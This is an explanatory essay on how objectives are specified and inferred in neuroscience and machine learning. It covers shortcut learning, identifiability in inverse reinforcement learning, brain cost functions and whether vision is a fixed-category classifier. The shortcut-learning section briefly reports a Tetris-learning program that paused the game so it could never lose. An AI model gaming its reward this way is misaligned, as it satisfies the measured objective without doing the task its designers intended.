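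Hamrick and Mohamed also apply Marr's levels to parts of a system. DQN processes the screen with a convolutional network, which applies the same operations across the whole image. They describe the goal of such a network as handling spatial data regardless of where things are. This is useful for naming objects but a drawback for locating them. For example, a network that outputs "cup" wherever the cup stands has discarded the position information needed to pick it up.

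Their example of a hospital tool shows how much can get lost when a task is reduced to a number. The tool is meant to improve patients' outcomes by predicting when someone's condition will get worse. Its designers have to decide what counts as a useful prediction, since an accurate one may come too late for anyone to act on it, and frequent alerts may tire the staff. Even grouping the measurements into six-hour blocks affects the predictions and how researchers judge them. An objective that measures only how often the predictions come true leaves out most of these considerations.

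Reaching for a target seems easier to reduce to a number, since the error is a distance. Models of movement often square this distance, so a miss of 10 cm counts as 100 times as bad as a miss of 1 cm. *Interference and Shaping in Sensorimotor Adaptations with Rewards* says squared error is mathematically and computationally convenient and often a good approximation, but tends to penalise large errors too heavily. Like the experiments it models, it gives a reward for hitting the target and nothing for missing, so a miss of 1 cm is as bad as a miss of 10 cm. Neither squared error nor this all-or-nothing reward seems right for picking up a cup of hot coffee.

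### Stars, moons and metal tokens

Simplified objectives are a problem because there are often ways to do well on them without performing the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects cases in which networks learned what it calls shortcuts, which are rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail in more challenging conditions.

They illustrate this with a small network they trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers changed the positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to go by the objects' location and ignore their shape.

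At least three rules label every training picture correctly. A network could go by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, which was lower for the moons because they were smaller than the stars. The objective therefore provides no reason to prefer one rule over another. People would normally go by shape, but nothing in the training data indicates that shape matters. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have used location in this way. What a network learns therefore depends on its design and training data as well as its objective.

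The formula for cross-entropy helps explain why a network might stop at a shortcut. Suppose location alone lets it give the correct label a probability of 0.99 on every picture. The average L is then 0.01, so also learning about shapes could lower it by at most 0.01. Geirhos and colleagues report that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor, and that a modified objective can force them to use all available information. Better objectives can therefore prevent some shortcuts, but researchers usually discover a shortcut only when a network fails unexpectedly.

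One network appeared to have learned to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals, but it did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from a metal token in the image. Since pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, this was enough for fairly good predictions. Anyone who used this network to estimate how much computation it takes to diagnose pneumonia would have measured the computation for a different task, perhaps a much easier one.

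Other networks failed to recognise cows on a beach because the cows in their training pictures had usually stood on grass. Networks also relied heavily on texture, so they classified a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Programs that learn from rewards find shortcuts too. One algorithm meant to learn Tetris learned to pause the game so that it could never lose.

Adversarial examples are a more extreme case. These are images that someone has altered very slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a network gives a completely different answer. Geirhos and colleagues think shortcuts explain at least part of this, because the alterations change patterns that people can't see but that predict the label well. Networks also misclassify some unaltered photographs. ImageNet-A is a collection of natural images that several of the best networks of the time consistently got wrong.

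Jonas took part in a project that found such images, and he told Open Philanthropy that finding them was relatively easy. He concludes that vision networks aren't learning what people think they are, and that researchers haven't found the right way to measure the task. He also points out that much simpler methods classify objects quite well. The nearest-neighbours method, for example, gives a new picture the label of the stored examples it most resembles. Such methods do less well than neural networks, but well enough that Jonas finds it hard to tell how complex the underlying task is.

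These failures come from networks built in 2020 or earlier, so they don't show how often a 2026 model makes the same mistakes. ImageNet-A would be misleading in any case, because its creators chose images that networks of that period got wrong. Geirhos and colleagues expected that researchers would have to replace such tests as models improved. The stars and moons example still shows that several different functions can get a perfect score on an objective and on a test set of the same kind.

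Animals and people also take shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were actually smelling the paint. A student who memorises a textbook may do better in a multiple-choice exam than one who understands the subject. These examples weaken any argument that networks can't resemble brains because they take shortcuts. They also show that researchers' description of a task may not match what an animal is doing.

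### The mouse and the two boxes

Researchers could avoid guessing the brain's objective if they could infer it from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts this by looking for the rewards that an observed behaviour would maximise. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that many different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

Suppose a mouse lives in two connected boxes. Once a minute it can stay where it is or cross to the other box. Whenever researchers put it in the left box, it crosses to the right box and stays there. They assume that the mouse gets a reward each minute that depends only on which box it ends up in, and that it values each minute's reward at 90% of the previous minute's. The mouse does whatever gives it the largest total.

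The mouse's behaviour is then optimal for any pair of rewards in which the right box is worth at least as much as the left. The table shows four such pairs, and what a mouse in the left box should do for each if the researchers make crossing unpleasant enough to cancel out 50 units of reward.

| Left box, per minute | Right box, per minute | Best choice when crossing is free | Best choice when crossing costs 50 |
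|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Cross | Stay |
| 0 | 100 | Cross | Cross |
| −100 | 0 | Cross | Cross |
| 0 | 0 | Either | Stay |

A reward of 1 per minute for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, which is less than the 50-unit penalty for crossing, so the mouse should stay put. A reward of 100 per minute is worth 1,000, so the mouse should still cross. The changed cage therefore lets the researchers distinguish some reward functions that they couldn't tell apart before. But they have to know the size of the penalty, which is itself a fact about the mouse's rewards.

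Even in the changed cage, they could not distinguish a mouse that likes the right box from one that dislikes the left. Rewards of 0 for the left box and 100 for the right differ from rewards of −100 and 0 only by a constant, and adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best.

The last row, where everything has zero value, fits any behavior. Researchers can exclude it if they assume that a mouse with several equally good options would sometimes take each of them, because this mouse never stays in the left box. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows how much the set of possible rewards depends on assumptions like this.

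Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function that makes the observed behaviour most clearly better than the alternatives. In this example, their rule would select the largest difference in reward that the researchers allow between the boxes. This gives a definite answer, but the mouse's behaviour provides no evidence that the difference is large.

### Changing the conditions

Researchers could learn more from a mouse that sometimes makes mistakes, because they could measure how often it chooses each option. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) count the unknowns that remain when an agent chooses at random but favors better actions. If there are n situations with k actions in each, and the reward may depend on both the situation and the action, there are n × k rewards to find. The choice frequencies in each situation must add up to 1,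 so they provide only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, however long the researchers watch. For a mouse with two boxes and two actions, there are four rewards and two independent frequencies, so two unknowns remain.

These unknowns remain because an action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for the later rewards it leads to, and choice frequencies do not distinguish the two. Cao and colleagues also prove that researchers can recover the rewards, apart from a constant, if they observe agents with the same rewards in two sufficiently different environments.

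Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, find a similar pattern in experiments on people. In a typical experiment, someone briefly sees a tilted bar and reports its angle. The researchers model this person as combining noisy visual evidence with a prior, an expectation about which angles are common. In the model, the person then gives the answer that minimises the expected loss, where the loss is the size of the error raised to some power.

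If the noise is small and the same on every trial, the prior and the loss function can compensate for each other. Write J for how sensitive vision is at each angle. A person with one prior and a loss of power p₁ gives the same reports as a person with a loss of power p₂ whose prior is

prior₂ ∝ prior₁ × J^((p₂ − p₁)/4).

Suppose J is 16 times as high for vertical bars as for diagonal ones. One person expects both kinds equally often and minimises squared error, so p₁ = 2. Another expects vertical bars 16^(2/4) = 4 times as often as diagonal ones and minimises the fourth power of the error, so p₂ = 4. Their reports would be indistinguishable. An experimenter who assumed squared error because it is convenient would wrongly conclude that the second person expects both kinds equally often.

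Varying the noise usually solves the problem. Experimenters can show the bar for different lengths of time or at different contrasts, without knowing exactly how much the noise changes. Different combinations of prior and loss usually predict different changes in the errors, so with enough trials only the right combination fits. Hahn and colleagues proved this for small noise and checked it with simulations and data from earlier experiments. The result helps research on simple judgments, but the stimulus varied along a single dimension and the loss function had to come from a single family.

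Recordings from inside a network could also help. Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021), in *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, simulated eight neurons with a single on-off input. They optimised the network to fire exactly two spikes for one value of the input and six for the other. This goal was hard to guess from the neurons' responses, but their method recovered it from the activity alone. They could then predict how the other neurons should adjust if one died.

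The method has to assign a reward to each combination of active and silent neurons. Eight neurons and one input have only 512 combinations, but a thousand neurons have about 10^301, so researchers would have to make strong assumptions about which rewards are plausible. The method also assumes that each neuron acts to move the network into rewarding states. The recovered reward is only half of a computational-level description in Marr's sense. It describes what the network does, which is to fire two or six spikes, but not why that would be useful to an animal.

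All these results depend on some assumption about how behaviour relates to the objective. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that the usual assumptions treat behaviour as optimal with some noise added, which will be wrong in most situations. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* cites a theorem that any admissible decision rule (roughly, one that no other rule beats in every case) is optimal for at least one combination of prior and cost function. So when researchers find an objective for which some behaviour is optimal, they still need evidence that the brain uses that objective.

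### A brain with many objectives

The arguments so far count against finding one simple objective for a cognitive task, but the brain might have many objectives. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording hypothesise that the brain optimises cost functions, which are objectives whose values learning reduces. They also hypothesise that these functions differ between brain areas and change as the brain develops, and that learning takes place in specialised structures suited to particular problems, such as storing memories or routing information.

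Marblestone and colleagues' first hypothesis is that the brain has ways to work out how each neuron should change to improve a result, and ways to specify which result to improve. This is a stronger claim than saying that the brain can be described as optimising something. Almost any process can be described that way, since even the laws of physics minimise a quantity called action.

The cost functions would mostly come from inside the brain, because the world rarely supplies correct answers. A baby might learn to recognise faces in stages. An inborn rule could direct attention to anything resembling two dots above a line, which would provide enough examples to train a face-recognising area. Signals from areas that deal with social rewards could then train it to notice expressions. Other areas might learn by predicting what the eyes will see next, or by using what the baby sees to predict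 what it will hear. Marblestone and colleagues suggest that specifying a cost function may have been much easier for evolution than specifying the finished circuit.

A few cost functions and learning rules could produce many different computations. In *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky* (2016), Karnofsky asks whether the brain might do most of its important work with a small number of basic algorithms. Marblestone distinguishes the learning rule from the computations it produces. Artificial networks usually learn by backpropagation, yet once trained they compute very different things. The cortex might likewise use one learning rule throughout but run different algorithms in different areas. He leaves open the possibility that the brain uses a small number of algorithms, but adds that "small" might mean 20 instead of one.

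A simple account of how the brain learns would not give a simple account of what the adult brain does. Suppose an area learns by predicting the next image from the eyes. Once trained, it might help someone catch a ball. A forecaster who knew the objective function would know something about how the area developed, but to estimate its compute would still have to find out how accurately and how fast it must track the ball.

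Marblestone and colleagues had limited evidence for their proposal and presented it as a set of hypotheses to test. Jonas was unconvinced by a looser version, that the brain is like deep learning because both are optimisation. He suspects researchers are too quick to believe that the brain does whatever is popular in machine learning at the time. The approach is still in use. *Beyond the reducing valve*, a 2026 paper on altered states of consciousness, describes a research programme that builds networks with different objectives, structures, learning rules and training data and compares them with brains. So far, networks with quite different objectives have predicted the brain's visual responses about equally well.

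If the brain has many cost functions, then Jonas is right that any one of them is an extreme simplification. But a full list, with the order in which they operate, might describe quite accurately how the brain learns, and it would give researchers something definite to look for.

### What next-word prediction can do

A simple objective might also be enough if the environment is complicated. *Reward Is Enough* (Silver et al., 2021) proposes that an agent could develop all the abilities people associate with intelligence by learning to maximise a single reward in a rich enough environment. A squirrel that only wants food still has to recognise nuts, climb trees, remember where it hid things and watch its rivals, so nobody needs to write a separate objective for each ability.

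Language models provide the best evidence that something like this can work. In the main stage of their training, they predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. The objective is cross-entropy, the same formula as for the cow, with tens of thousands of labels instead of three. Suppose a text contains "47 × 63 = 2,961" and the whole answer counts as one word. A model that can't multiply might give 2,961 a probability of 0.001, for an L of 6.9, while one that can might give it 0.99, for an L of 0.01. Since the training texts also include computer programs, legal arguments and chess games, a model can lower its average L by getting better at all of these.

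Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the models further, for example by rewarding them for solving mathematics problems correctly or writing programs that pass tests. Models trained in these two stages can write software and solve difficult mathematics problems, the kinds of task Carlsmith used as examples. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues cited BERT, an earlier language model that had learned to choose between arguments partly by looking for the word "not". It would have been hard to predict from such results how capable training on text would make later models. Jonas said in 2019 that he was very sceptical of deep reinforcement learning as a paradigm, and this doubt now looks mistaken as a view about AI.

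This progress shows that a system can gain broad ability from an objective simpler than the task. The complexity can come from the training data, and the network can learn much of what matters without anyone specifying it. Designers can therefore build a system that does a task they cannot define precisely.

But the objective still doesn't describe the task. A model that gives the word "large" in a medical text a probability of 0.01 because it expected "big" gets the same L as one that gives the correct dose of a drug a probability of 0.01. If the text contains the misprint "47 × 63 = 2,951", a model that multiplies correctly gets a worse L than one that reproduces the misprint. A language model is accurately described, by the form of its objective, as a fixed-category classifier that sorts passages by their next word, but this description omits nearly everything people use the model for.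 The later rewards come closer to what people want, but a program can pass its tests and still have faults they don't cover.

Developers therefore can't tell from the objective alone whether a model can referee a scientific paper. They have to compare its reviews with human referees' reviews of an agreed range of papers. They can then measure the FLOP/s it uses without knowing the brain's objective or the model's.

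The functional method can't avoid the problem this way, because its artificial system has to match a particular brain region. Suppose a patch of visual cortex learned by predicting its next input, and in an adult it guides the hand towards a cup. A network that predicted the same inputs equally well might use far more or far less computation than guiding the hand requires.

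## Why vision is probably not sorting into fixed categories

Eric Jonas's example of an over-simplified objective comes from vision. He told Open Philanthropy that he is fairly confident the visual system does not classify objects into one of k categories. This is an expert's unproven judgement, and whether it is right also depends on which version of the idea he is denying, since some are much easier to refute than others.

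In its strictest form, the hypothesis is that vision works as a fixed-category classifier, which assigns each image exactly one of k predetermined labels and passes only that label to the rest of the brain.

The hypothesis also needs some limit on k, since any device with a finite number of outputs is a classifier if k can be as large as we like. A digital thermometer that reads from −50.0 to 50.0 degrees in tenths sorts temperatures into 1,001 categories, but this is an odd way to describe it because it leaves out that 20.1 is close to 20.2 and far from −30. For the hypothesis to mean much, the labels have to be more like separate words, and few enough for a system to learn each one from examples.

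### How much information a label carries

Naming the right one of k equally likely labels conveys log₂ k bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. With 1,000 labels, that is about 10 bits per image.

People can recognise far more than 1,000 things. *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) cites an estimate of tens of thousands of objects. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Kate Storrs, June 11, 2020* (2020), Storrs, a vision researcher at Justus Liebig University in Germany, suggested reaching a larger number by counting the common nouns and allowing perhaps 100 or 1,000 individually recognisable instances of each. If we assume there are 10,000 such nouns, 1,000 instances of each would make ten million labels.

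The rate of recognition also matters. Won Mok Shim, a neuroscientist at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, reports a fair amount of consensus that people can recognise about ten images per second (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor Won Mok Shim, August 7, 2019*, 2019).

| Labels on the list | Bits per image | Bits per second at ten images a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
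| 30,000 | 15 | 150 |
| 10,000,000 | 23 | 230 |

Making the list of labels 10,000 times as long adds only 13 bits per image. So if labels are a poor description of what vision produces, the main reason is probably the form of the output rather than a shortage of labels.

Compare the labels with a short description of one object. Suppose it contains one of 10,000 nouns, a position along three axes with 100 steps each, and three angles of orientation with 36 steps each. That comes to about 13 + 20 + 16 = 49 bits, roughly twice as many as a label from the longest list in the table. But to express the same description as a single label, the list would need

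10,000 × 100³ × 36³ ≈ 5e14 entries.

Someone who saw an example of a new category every second would need about 15 million years to see them all. If vision gives seven separate answers instead, nobody has to see every category, because learning to judge the distance of a cup also helps with judging the distance of a jug.

None of these figures limits how much computation vision requires. Working out whether White can force a win from a given chess position may take an enormous search, even though the answer is one bit. Copying a photograph produces millions of bits with almost no arithmetic. For vision, DiCarlo and colleagues imagine a world in which an object produces the same pattern on the retina every time someone sees it. A system could recognise a nearly unlimited number of objects there just by matching patterns, and machines already beat people at this. In the real world, the pattern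 changes with the object's position, distance and angle, and with the light and the surroundings, so almost every encounter is unique. The label "cup" carries the same number of bits in both worlds, but finding it is much harder in the real one.

### Twenty chairs

Storrs told Open Philanthropy that it is almost impossible to say how many categories people can recognise. Categories are fuzzy, and she thinks the concept isn't rich enough to describe what human vision does. You have probably seen tens of thousands of chairs. You immediately recognised each one as a chair, but you also saw many properties that set it apart from other chairs. Storrs thinks one of the great powers of vision is that it produces a description people can divide up to suit whatever they are doing.

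Suppose a village hall has twenty different chairs. Someone might ask you to fetch the ones with red seats, the ones that look sturdy enough to stand on, or the ones a child could carry. The chairs can form 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible groups. If vision gave you only the label "chair" for each, you could pick out two of these groups: all the chairs or none of them. Splitting the label into armchairs, folding chairs and stools would raise the number to 2^3 = 8.

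A defender of the hypothesis could propose that vision gives every chair its own label. You could then pick out any group of chairs, but only if you already knew which ones belonged in it. The label "chair 4,812" doesn't indicate whether the chair is sturdy, so you would have to learn that separately for each chair, and you couldn't judge one you had never seen. People judge unfamiliar chairs all the time, so they must be able to see things like how thick the legs are.

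The defender might instead propose many classifiers working side by side, one for colour, one for sturdiness, and so on. This is more plausible, but it gives up the claim that vision assigns one label to each image. It also requires someone to know the useful properties in advance, but a person can look around the hall for chairs that would fit in the back of a particular car even if nobody has ever sorted chairs that way.

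### Bottles, gestures and goals

Storrs thinks that naming the main object in an image is a tiny portion of what vision can do. She describes the core of vision as understanding the world as a three-dimensional space that one can move through, containing objects with orientations, materials, depth and affordances (the actions they make possible). She guesses that the brain recognises objects only by building on this kind of description.

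Konrad Kording told Open Philanthropy that people also want vision to answer questions such as "can I grasp this water bottle? Can I hold it there?" Classifying the object as a bottle does not answer either question, because it may be too wide for one hand or out of reach, and there may be no room for it where the person wants to hold it.

Storrs and Kording seem to differ about what should replace the list of labels. Her account suggests a general description of the scene that serves many purposes. If she is right, an engineer could in principle write down what that description must contain. Kording thinks the right output depends on exactly what other parts of the brain need from vision. He says there are a vast number of questions about what they need, and that the only way to define them is to build a system that learns all the relevant pieces. On his view, nobody could finish the specification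 before building the system.

Shim adds that a person's goal changes what vision extracts from the same input. Someone looking for their keys in a crowded room needs different information from someone trying to read a stranger's body language, even if the light reaching their eyes is identical. If Shim is right, vision computes something more like f(image, goal) than the f(image) that a classifier computes from the image alone.

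A reasonable reply is that vision might always produce the same description of an image, regardless of the task, and other parts of the brain might select from it. Some evidence from IT, the last area of the ventral stream, supports this. DiCarlo and colleagues report that changing the task affects the responses of IT neurons, but that the effects are typically small compared with those of changing the image. The reply still wouldn't save the hypothesis that vision passes on one label, because a single label leaves very little to select from.

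Shim's research concerns V1, which sends signals to later visual areas and also receives many from them. V1 sends more connections back to the relay between the eye and the cortex than it receives from there. Vision scientists traditionally regarded V1 as the first stage of a one-way process, where it detects simple features and passes them forward.

Some of V1's activity is hard to explain with the forward signals alone. When two lights flash alternately in different places, people may see one light moving between them. Shim and her colleagues used brain scans to show that V1 fills in the gap in such displays. In some illusions, two objects cover equal areas of the retina but perspective makes one look larger, and V1's activity reflects the perceived size. Kording adds that researchers can find signals about movement and expectations in V1.

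Feedback counts less strongly against the hypothesis than goals do because, in Marr's terms, it is mostly evidence about the algorithm. A system could send signals back and forth many times before settling on a single label, and the brain may do something like this. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream’s execution*, found that information sufficient to identify the objects in many difficult images emerged in monkeys' IT only after 150 to 200 milliseconds. They concluded that loops in the circuitry are critical to recognising these objects. Shim mentions the theory that feedback carries predictions, which V1 compares with the signals from the eyes, but considers the evidence for it incomplete. She says researchers still don't really know what the feedback connections do.

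### The patient who could post a card

Researchers found more direct evidence in a patient known as DF, who nearly died of carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014) report in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* that she could no longer recognise common objects, or even her husband, by sight, although she could still see colours and textures fairly well. She also could not tell a square block from a rectangular one with the same surface area. Neurologists call this condition visual form agnosia.

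The Royal Society of Biology's *Unconscious Vision* contains a first-hand account of testing DF with a pencil. She could report that it was yellow, but her guesses about its orientation were no better than chance. She then asked to have a look at it, and as she reached out to take it, her hand turned to match its orientation exactly. Goodale, Milner and colleagues (1991), in *A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them*, measured her movements and found them strikingly accurate for objects whose size, shape and orientation she could not perceive.

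Melvyn Goodale and David Milner proposed that the brain has two visual systems. In their account, the ventral stream, where DF had extensive damage, is used to perceive objects. The dorsal stream, which runs from the early visual areas to the back of the parietal lobe, near the top of the head, guides actions. Some patients with dorsal damage show roughly the opposite pattern to DF, perceiving objects fairly well but making errors when they reach for them.

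Hesse and Schenk (2014), in *Delayed action does not always require the ventral stream*, ran one of the most careful tests of DF's ability, comparing her with ten women of similar age. Each woman picked up a card, 8 cm across and 1 cm thick, from a horizontal position and had four seconds to post it through a slot like that of a letter box. The slot was 12 cm long and 3 cm wide, and the researchers set it at one of four angles between vertical and 67.5 degrees. Each viewing condition had 32 trials.

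A card of that size will go through the slot even if it is about 14 degrees out of line, so getting it through is a fairly loose test. Hesse and Schenk therefore also measured the card's angle 2 cm before it reached the slot, when the woman could not yet feel whether the angle was right.

DF posted the card successfully every time, and her errors in angle did not differ significantly from those of the other women. This was true even when goggles blocked her view for three seconds before the signal to start and throughout the movement. But when Hesse and Schenk asked her to hold the card beside the slot and turn it to the same angle, she did far worse than the others, although she could see both the slot and her hand. Her vision therefore supplied an angle that she could use to post the card but not to show what she saw. The label "slot" would not have been enough to turn the card correctly,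 because it does not specify an angle.

### Did DF rely on touch?

Thomas Schenk had earlier suggested a different explanation for DF's grasping, based on touch. A person who picks up a block feels how wide it is and can use this to correct the next attempt, while someone who only estimates the width by eye gets no such feedback. In *No dissociation between perception and action in patient DF* (2012), he used a mirror to separate the image of an object from the object itself, and found that DF's grasp was normal only when touch gave her feedback. He concluded that touch compensated for her poor perception of size, so her grasping was not good evidence for a separate visual system.

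Whitwell and colleagues replied that reaching for an object that isn't there is a kind of mime, which requires the perception of shape that DF lacked. They repeated the experiment with a real block always behind the mirror. The block she saw varied in width while the one she touched stayed the same, so she could not learn from touch whether she had opened her hand correctly. She still adjusted her grip to the block in the mirror. In another test, they let her pick up each block right after she estimated its width. If a lack of feedback had caused her poor estimates, this should have improved them, but it did not.

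A second experiment by Hesse and Schenk supports the same conclusion for posting. They replaced the slot with a picture on a monitor, so the card hit the screen whatever its angle. When the goggles hid the whole scene during the movement, DF was again about as accurate as ten other women. When only the slot disappeared, the other women became more accurate but she did not. After a three-second delay, her average error was about 10 degrees, while theirs was below 6. Hesse and Schenk suspect that the other women remembered the slot's angle relative to the visible surroundings and that DF could not.

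It is harder to say which parts of DF's brain made this possible. Her damage extends to the dorsal stream and has grown since the first scans. Other researchers compared her earlier results with those of 20 new participants and found her posting slightly but significantly worse than normal. Her grip also changes less with the width of a block than other people's does. Hesse and Schenk's findings contradict one part of Goodale and Milner's theory, the claim that people always need the ventral stream to act after a delay. *Still holding after all these years* (2019) nevertheless maintains that DF provides compelling evidence for the theory's main division between perception and action.

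The strict hypothesis fails whichever part of DF's brain computed the angle of the slot, because her vision supplied that angle. Someone could still propose that the ventral stream alone sorts images into categories, and that other parts of the brain handle everything else.

### Recognition in a single glance

Researchers who study the ventral stream have good reasons to focus on categories. DiCarlo and colleagues define object recognition as the ability to assign labels, such as nouns, to particular objects. They acknowledge that vision also tracks objects, separates them from their surroundings, and helps people avoid obstacles and grasp things, but they leave these tasks out of their review.

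They concentrate on what they call core object recognition, the ability to tell one object from all other possible objects after seeing it for less than 200 milliseconds. The viewer gets no hint about which object will appear or where, and has to recognise it despite changes in its position, size, angle and background.

This definition includes much of what a task specification needs, and its time limit is realistic. People usually look at one point for 200 to 500 milliseconds before moving their eyes, so core recognition is roughly what they can do in a single glance. At their fastest, people respond to a picture in about 350 milliseconds and monkeys in about 250. Part of that time is spent making the response, and electrical recordings from people show signs of recognition within 150 milliseconds.

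DiCarlo and colleagues call core recognition a "potentially tractable gateway" to understanding object recognition. They chose it partly because it keeps what they consider the central difficulty, recognising the same object across very different images. A theory that solved this problem would be valuable even if it left out other parts of vision, such as guiding grasping, so their position is compatible with Storrs's.

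Even in this narrower task, an image can have more than one correct label. The labels in their definition range from precise to coarse, so the same animal could correctly be labeled Rex, a dog or a mammal. An image may also contain several objects. The experimenter chooses which question the monkey or person answers.

### Reading position as well as identity from IT

DiCarlo and colleagues report that researchers can identify an object from the activity of only a few hundred IT neurons. They count each neuron's spikes over a short period, multiply each count by a weight and add up the results. The answer is usually right even if the object has moved or changed size.

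Most IT neurons respond to many kinds of object, so they don't act as labels for single categories. One neuron, which DiCarlo and colleagues consider typical, responded strongly to about 10% of 213 pictures of objects. Naselaris, Allen and Kay also point out, in *Extensive sampling for complete models of individual brains*, that researchers who use too few pictures can mistake a neuron that responds to yellow for one that responds to bananas.

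If IT only had to produce category labels, it could discard an object's position and size. Hong, Yamins and colleagues (2016), in *Explicit information for category-orthogonal object properties increases along the ventral stream*, tested whether it does. They used 5,760 images of 64 objects from eight categories, including chairs, boats and faces. Each object appeared at a random position, size and angle in front of an unrelated photograph, so the background gave no information about the category. The researchers recorded activity in IT and in V4, an earlier area in the ventral stream, in macaques, then tried to estimate each object's properties from weighted sums of this activity.

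An invented example with two neurons shows how the same activity can carry both identity and position. Let c be 1 for a cup and 0 for a horse, and let x be the object's distance to the right of centre, in degrees. Suppose the neurons fire at these rates:

A = 10 + 5c + 2x

B = 10 + 5c − 2x

For a cup two degrees to the right, A fires 19 times a second and B fires 11 times. Their sum is always 20 + 10c, so a sum of 30 means a cup. Their difference is always 4x, so a difference of 8 means two degrees to the right. For a horse one degree to the left, the rates are 8 and 12, so the sum is 20 and the difference is −4. Neither rate alone is enough to tell what the object is or where it is, but adding and subtracting the two rates gives both.

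This works because changing the object raises or lowers both rates together, while moving it raises one and lowers the other. *Orthogonal neural representations support perceptual judgments of natural stimuli* (2025) calls such directions of change orthogonal and explains that they let a decoder read each feature without interference from the other.

Hong and colleagues found that IT carried information about an object's position, size and pose, as well as its category. Every such property they measured was easier to decode from IT than from earlier areas. The result for position is the most surprising, because researchers often think of position as a simple property that early visual areas handle. Decoders using IT activity were roughly as accurate as people. The pattern of which properties were easy or hard to decode also matched human performance more closely in IT than in V4.

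This is strong evidence that the ventral stream does not reduce an image to a category by the time signals reach IT. It is weaker evidence about what the ventral stream is for. An experimenter may be able to decode information that the rest of the brain never uses, and information about position could be left over from a process that serves to find the category. The match with human performance makes it more likely that the brain uses this information, but doesn't prove that it does.

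Depth is central to Storrs's account of vision, but Gunay (2025), in *Decoding Object Depth from the Macaque IT Cortex*, describes its representation in IT as relatively unexplored. She used 465 photographs of single objects to test whether a decoder could recover depth from IT.

### How rich is seeing?

Even if vision doesn't sort what we see into a list of labels, it may not produce a complete model of everything in view. Storrs cautions that much of our impression of the richness of vision is an illusion. She points out that we don't see crisply, or in colour, at the edges of our visual field, though we feel as if we see the whole scene that way. She suggests that biological vision may use shortcuts, as networks do when they sort images by texture or background.

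In the hall with twenty chairs, you would probably have to look at the chair in the far corner before you could say whether it had arms, even though you might feel that you can see all twenty clearly. Your vision doesn't need to work out every chair's shape in advance, as long as it can do so when you need to know. An engineer who required a machine to describe all twenty chairs in full detail at every glance would be asking for more than people can do.

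This makes the strict hypothesis less absurd as a description of one brief glance, but vision as a whole does not consist of assigning each image one label from a fixed list. A person can look at the same chair again to answer a different question about it, and can grasp an object they can't name.

The claim that the ventral stream only categorises objects is also probably wrong, given what Hong and colleagues could decode from IT, though categorisation may be its main purpose. The much weaker claim that people can categorise objects quickly and accurately is true. A network that matched people at core object recognition would also have this ability, but it might still be unable to tell which chair is safe to stand on.

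## What networks trained on different tasks show about visual cortex

Nobody can look up the task of a patch of visual cortex, so neuroscientists have tried to infer it by comparing the cortex with artificial networks whose tasks are known. They train networks on different tasks, measure how well each network predicts the activity of real neurons, and note which task gave the best predictions. If networks trained to name objects predict the inferior temporal cortex (IT) better than all other networks, perhaps IT's task is to name objects. This inference looked fairly strong in 2014, but it has grown weaker as researchers have tested more networks.

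### Predicting a neuron from a network

A typical comparison has five steps. The numbers below are for the monkey IT recordings that Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) used in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*.

1. Train a network on a task, such as naming the object in a photograph, then stop adjusting its connections.
2. Show the same 2,560 images to the network and to the monkeys. For each image, record the outputs of the units in one layer of the network, which are its features, and the activity at each of 168 electrodes.
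3. For each electrode, use 90% of the images to find the weighted sum of features that comes closest to the recorded activity.
4. Use the same weights to predict the activity for the other 256 images, and calculate the correlation between the predictions and the recordings. Repeat this ten times.
5. Divide the result by the highest score that the noise in the recordings allows.

Suppose a network had only two features, one for curved outlines and one for the colour red. If the best weights for some electrode are 3 and 2, an image with feature values of 4 and 1 gives a predicted response of 3 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 14. Real networks can have thousands of features, enough to fit 2,304 images almost perfectly by coincidence. Testing on new images exposes these coincidences. Many researchers also use ridge regression, which makes them less likely by choosing the weights that minimise

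(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of squared weights).

The number λ sets how strongly large weights are penalized. The test is still lenient, because no single unit in the network has to behave like the neuron as long as some weighted sum of units does.

The fifth step is necessary because a neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and even a perfect model can't predict random variation. The noise ceiling is the score that a perfect model would get on the recordings. Suppose a neuron's average response has a variance of 9 across images, and random variation adds another 9 to each showing. A perfect model's predictions would have a correlation of √(9/18) ≈ 0.71 with the responses to single showings. Averaging nine showings of each image cuts the random variance to 1 and raises the ceiling to √(9/10) ≈ 0.95. A network that scores 0.57 on single showings would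 score about 0.76 on the averages. Dividing each score by its ceiling gives 80% both times, as it should, because the network is the same.

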